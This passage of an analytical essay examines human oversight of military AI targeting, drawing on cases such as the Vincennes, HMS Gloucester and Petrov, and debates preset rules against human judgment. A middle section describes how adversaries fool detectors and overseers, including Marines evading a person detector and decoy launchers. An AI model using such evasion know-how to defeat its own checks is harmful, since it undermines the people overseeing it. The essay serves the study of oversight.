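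The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, watched the same aircraft and judged that it wasn't a threat. He wasn't in a gun battle, and he noticed that the aircraft was emitting no radar signals that would suggest an attack. A second judge could have helped because the two captains didn't make the same error, but nobody compared their assessments in time.

### HMS Gloucester: a correct hunch with a wrong explanation

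In February 1991 the British destroyer HMS Gloucester was escorting the American battleship Missouri off Kuwait. Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley, in charge of the destroyer's air defence, saw a radar contact leave the coast and felt almost at once that it was a missile. American A-6 attack aircraft often returned by the same route at a similar speed, and their pilots tended to keep the signal that identifies friendly aircraft turned off. Riley's main radar didn't show altitude. A second radar showed the contact at about 1,000 feet, lower than A-6s usually flew, and he fired two missiles at it.

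The contact was a Silkworm, an Iraqi anti-ship missile, and the engagement took 89 seconds. According to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, no ship had previously used a surface-to-air missile to stop an incoming missile in combat. So Riley couldn't have learned from earlier engagements of this kind, but he had watched many A-6s.

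Riley thought he had seen the contact accelerate away from the coast. When Klein examined the case for *Sources of Power*, the recordings showed no acceleration. Klein proposes that echoes from the land hide low-flying objects near the shore. The missile flew lower than an A-6, so it first became visible farther out to sea than Riley was used to, which could have looked like a burst of speed. If Klein is right, Riley noticed a real departure from normal traffic but misdescribed it as acceleration.

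This explanation fits the physics of radar, even if the missile flew at 375 feet, the altitude in one ship's records. But Klein found it after the event, when he knew that the contact was a missile. He could have tested it by showing officers recordings of missiles and A-6s and counting how often they told the two apart.

The Vincennes crew and Riley both described motion that their recordings didn't show, and both fired. A commander who listened only to their explanations couldn't have told which was right. An organisation that requires overseers to explain an override will therefore reject some good judgments along with bad ones. The altitude reading was better evidence than either explanation, because it came from another sensor and a third party could check it.

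### Stanislav Petrov: reasoning without examples

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. It then reported four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the flames of missile engines.

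Petrov couldn't recognise a nuclear attack of this kind from experience, since nobody had ever seen one, so he reasoned about what it should look like. The United States would have little reason to start a war with five missiles, because the Soviet Union could destroy it in return with its thousands of surviving weapons. He also had doubts about the warning system, which was new, and ground radars showed no missiles. In Rasmussen's terms this was knowledge-based behaviour, though Petrov also spoke of a gut feeling.

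Petrov's reasoning was sensible, but it assumed that the United States would not begin an attack with a small launch. An attacker who knew that Soviet officers would dismiss a small launch might begin with one. The radars provided more independent evidence, but missiles would take several minutes to come into their view, so the lack of radar detections meant little at first. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. His task was to assess the warning and report it so that others could decide, which gave him slightly more room for error than the captain of the Vincennes had.

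Petrov's case is better evidence about what helps people handle unfamiliar situations than about intuition. He was an engineer who understood how the warning system worked, so he had a reason to question it. An overseer who knew only the procedure for passing on an alarm would have had less basis for doubting one.

### Luck and selection

We can't estimate how often people are right from three famous decisions. If 100 officers each encountered one ambiguous radar contact and decided by tossing a coin, about 50 would be right. Some of those 50 would have saved a ship, and they would probably tell an interviewer that they had felt something was wrong. Kahneman and Klein warn that people who succeed by chance are prone to an illusion of skill. The same illusion can mislead those who write about them.

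We also know about these cases because of how they ended. If Riley had shot down an A-6, his case would be an example of friendly fire. If he had waited and the contact had been an A-6, hardly anyone would have heard of it. The selection effect is even stronger in Petrov's case, because if he had dismissed a real attack, there might have been no one to write about it. Years later he put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. If that estimate was right, we can learn little about his judgment from the good outcome.

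We can still learn from the cases how people noticed things and which information would have helped. To learn how often officers' judgments are right, someone would have to record every ambiguous contact, including the uneventful ones, along with what the officer thought before the outcome was known. Simulators make this possible for judgments about aircraft and missiles, but it is harder to do for judgments about the intentions of people in a car.

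### Deception as a deliberate shift

Unlike a natural hazard, an adversary can study an overseer's habits. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, points out that an adversary rarely plays by the same rules and often tries to change them. The adversary can also use deception to make a previously reliable cue misleading.

If 80% of an enemy's missile launchers give off a certain radar signal, compared with 5% of its other trucks, the signal is strong evidence that a truck is a launcher, because it is 16 times more common among launchers. Suppose the enemy then puts transmitters on ordinary trucks until 40% of them give off the signal, and silences launchers until only 20% of them do. The signal is now twice as common among ordinary trucks, so an analyst who still trusts it will do worse than one who ignores it. This change is called a concept shift,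 and it affects both analysts and detectors that learned from the old pattern.

An opponent can aim a trick at the AI, at the person, or at both:

- **The AI.** Paul Scharre, in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to approach a detector that had learned to recognise people walking. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. It detected none of them. A guard watching the same video would surely have wondered about a moving box.
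- **The person.** A forged message that a civilian convoy is nearby could lead an overseer to override a correct identification. The detector doesn't read messages, so the trick has no effect on it.
- **Both.** In 2022 Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that wooden copies of rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. From a drone, the copies looked like the real thing, so an analyst and an image detector could make the same mistake.

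A human check is most useful against attacks that fool the AI but leave traces obvious to a person. Johnson lists several ways to attack AI systems, including corrupting the data they learn from and feeding them false signals. Only some of these leave such traces. An opponent who knows that a person checks the AI's output also has a reason to look for tricks that fool both.

Peacetime measurements of error overlap can therefore overstate how many of an AI's errors a person will catch in war. In the earlier example, a person and an AI each made 20 errors and shared 12, so the person was right on the other 8 of the AI's errors. She would catch 40% of the AI's errors if they occurred at random, but an opponent who discovers some of the 12 shared errors can exploit only those, and she would then catch none.

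A person deciding whether to strike has a better chance of spotting a decoy if she has sources that the opponent would have to deceive separately. A wooden launcher looks real on camera, but a heat sensor or someone on the ground may reveal that it is fake. Experience helps less here than an independent view, although experienced people may be better at knowing when to ask for one.

### The case for preset rules

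Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that militaries put too much faith in last-minute human overrides. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, but most white vans are harmless, so soldiers look at how the vehicle moves and what it is near. Santoro says that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle put them in a model. If they aren't, he says, the person is relying on intuition shaped by stress and fatigue.

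He questions the usual argument that people should handle situations too new for an AI model. He doubts that one operator under extreme time pressure would do better than a model trained on extensive operational data. He thinks commanders should decide in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, how to balance missed threats against civilian deaths. In his view, operators should watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as a drift in the pattern of its engagements, and then step in.

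This is partly convincing, since two officers in the same unit shouldn't apply different standards for acceptable civilian harm because one of them is tired. But applying a rule also requires facts about the target. If commanders decide that striking an innocent target does four times as much harm as sparing a hostile one, the reasoning used for the pharmacist and the stroke doctor permits a strike only when the target is more than 80% likely to be hostile. Commanders can't decide that likelihood in advance, and distribution shift makes an AI's estimate of it unreliable. The Air Force's experimental target recogniser, with its misplaced 90% confidence, would have passed this threshold, and three out of four strikes would have been wrong.

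A preset rule can also rest on a category that doesn't fit the place where people use it. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both men on board. The British inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria covered such missiles worldwide and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The crew had about a minute to decide and didn't question the classification. The case counts against relying on the rule, but it also supports Santoro's doubts about the people who were supposed to correct it.

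His question about novelty has a good answer when the situation is new only to the model, as snow was to Maven's detector, but not when it is new to everyone. He also limits his claim to operators who have no more information than the system. Many overseers have more, such as one who has just heard by radio about an ally's new tanks.

Monitoring the system as a whole is also hard when feedback is poor. Michigan's hospitals could see that sepsis alerts had surged. A targeting cell could likewise see that its detector was proposing twice as many targets. But if the number of targets stayed the same and more of them were wrong, the cell would need to investigate strikes to find out.

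Some preset rules avoid these difficulties because they don't require anyone to classify the target correctly, so they are useful when the AI's confidence is unreliable. For instance, a commander can forbid strikes that rest on a single sensor, or require a second review in terrain where nobody has tested the detector.

### The case for human judgment

Rob Solly and Daniel Tarshish, who run a British decision-support consultancy, make the opposite argument in an article for CEPA, a think tank. They write that AI helps in familiar and predictable combat but struggles with new situations, where data is missing or unreliable. An AI-piloted vehicle may freeze when it meets something unexpected, or it may carry on without noticing. Solly and Tarshish say trained and experienced people would adapt by using mental models built from many different encounters.

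Solly and Tarshish's main example is the fall of Mosul in 2014. US Central Command expected Iraqi forces to repel a few thousand Islamic State fighters, but the Iraqi rolls included "ghost soldiers" who gave up half their pay in return for never reporting for duty. Solly and Tarshish conclude that AI couldn't have prevented the disaster because its data would have been wrong. They may be right, but people made the mistaken forecast. The example shows that bad data can mislead both people and machines, but it isn't evidence that experienced people adapt better.

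Johnson draws on the OODA loop to explain in more detail what people might contribute. In this model, developed by the US Air Force officer John Boyd, a fighter observes, orients himself, decides and acts. Orienting means interpreting observations using experience, culture and new information. Johnson argues that people can infer the best explanation for an unfamiliar event, while AI systems extend patterns from their training data. He thinks this ability gives people "a sporting chance" in the chaos of war.

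Petrov fits this description, as do the naval officers who explained odd aircraft with stories and the Israeli general who forced down an airliner. All of them reasoned to the explanation they found best. Johnson accepts that quick human judgments often produce biases and blind spots. He cites research that people defer to machines more as a task becomes more stressful, so an overseer's judgment may be least independent in the situations where Johnson most wants it.

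His contrast between people and machines is also less certain than it was in 2022. The human lead on ARC-AGI-3 is shrinking, so nobody can now assume that only humans can adapt to something new, though this doesn't show that AI can handle deception in war.

The two sides are partly discussing different situations. Santoro has in mind a hurried operator looking at the system's own data, while Johnson is mostly concerned with commanders who have to interpret an enemy's aims. The case for human judgment is stronger for the commanders, because context matters more and there is usually more time, than for the operator, unless the operator has relevant experience or information that the AI lacks. Neither side directly compares people and AI on unfamiliar targets.

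### How future officers use AI advice

The closest evidence on military users comes from Kahn and colleagues. In May 2025 they asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After answering, cadets saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets' results with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

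On the easier images, cadets switched to a wrong answer at the AI's suggestion in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, compared with 9.0% for the public. For trials where the advice was wrong, the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups and estimated rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change an answer when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, whereas the public paid little attention to this.

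Military training may not explain the gap, because the groups differed in other ways. In practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, when guessing would have given about 50%. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but they acknowledge that they can't prove training caused it.

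The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates how often people disregarded good advice. The researchers counted advice as rejected if someone kept their first answer. The number of trials they analysed is close to the total number of easy trials with AI advice, so the figure seems to include many people who were right from the start and agreed with the AI.

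The cadets saw familiar shapes, had a guide to compare them with and faced no enemy. The experiment therefore suggests that future officers can resist some bad advice when they can check it themselves. It doesn't show how they would respond to a disguised aircraft, or after months of using a system that had nearly always been right.

Real operations leave less time for checking. Kahn and colleagues write that in the 2026 war against Iran, US forces relied on Maven to bring information to senior commanders within minutes rather than the hours or days it once took, and that it helped them strike thousands of targets in a short time. In 1997 Klein predicted that commanders with better information would be pressed to decide faster and would end up as uncertain as before. An organisation could instead use some of the saved time for verification, but only if its commanders value verification more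 than speed.

### What current policy requires

US policy doesn't require a person to approve every use of force. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Santoro reads this as not specifying where the judgment takes place, so a decision about the system's design could count. The wording doesn't settle the dispute, because it is compatible with both his proposal and a requirement for human approval at the moment of firing.

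In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) thinks the flexibility is sensible. She argues that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. Her example is F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the flight computer sets the correct angle and a pilot's corrections would make a crash more likely. But a catapult launch is a highly regular task that engineers have tested many times, and no adversary is trying to deceive the computer. The example supports keeping people out of routine control, but it doesn't show that a machine should be left alone with an unfamiliar target.

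International texts mostly address the people who use the systems. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel to understand a system's limits and to reduce automation bias. A May 2025 draft from the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons also calls for measures against automation bias. Training can help, as the cadets' results suggest, but neither provision specifies how well an overseer must perform before a state may rely on them.

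Directive 3000.09 comes closer to such a standard for the machines. It calls for realistic tests of whether a weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures, and for training operators in what the system can and can't do. A military could extend the same tests to the whole team by mixing decoys and unfamiliar targets into exercises without warning, then recording how many mistaken strikes and how many correct ones the overseer stopped.
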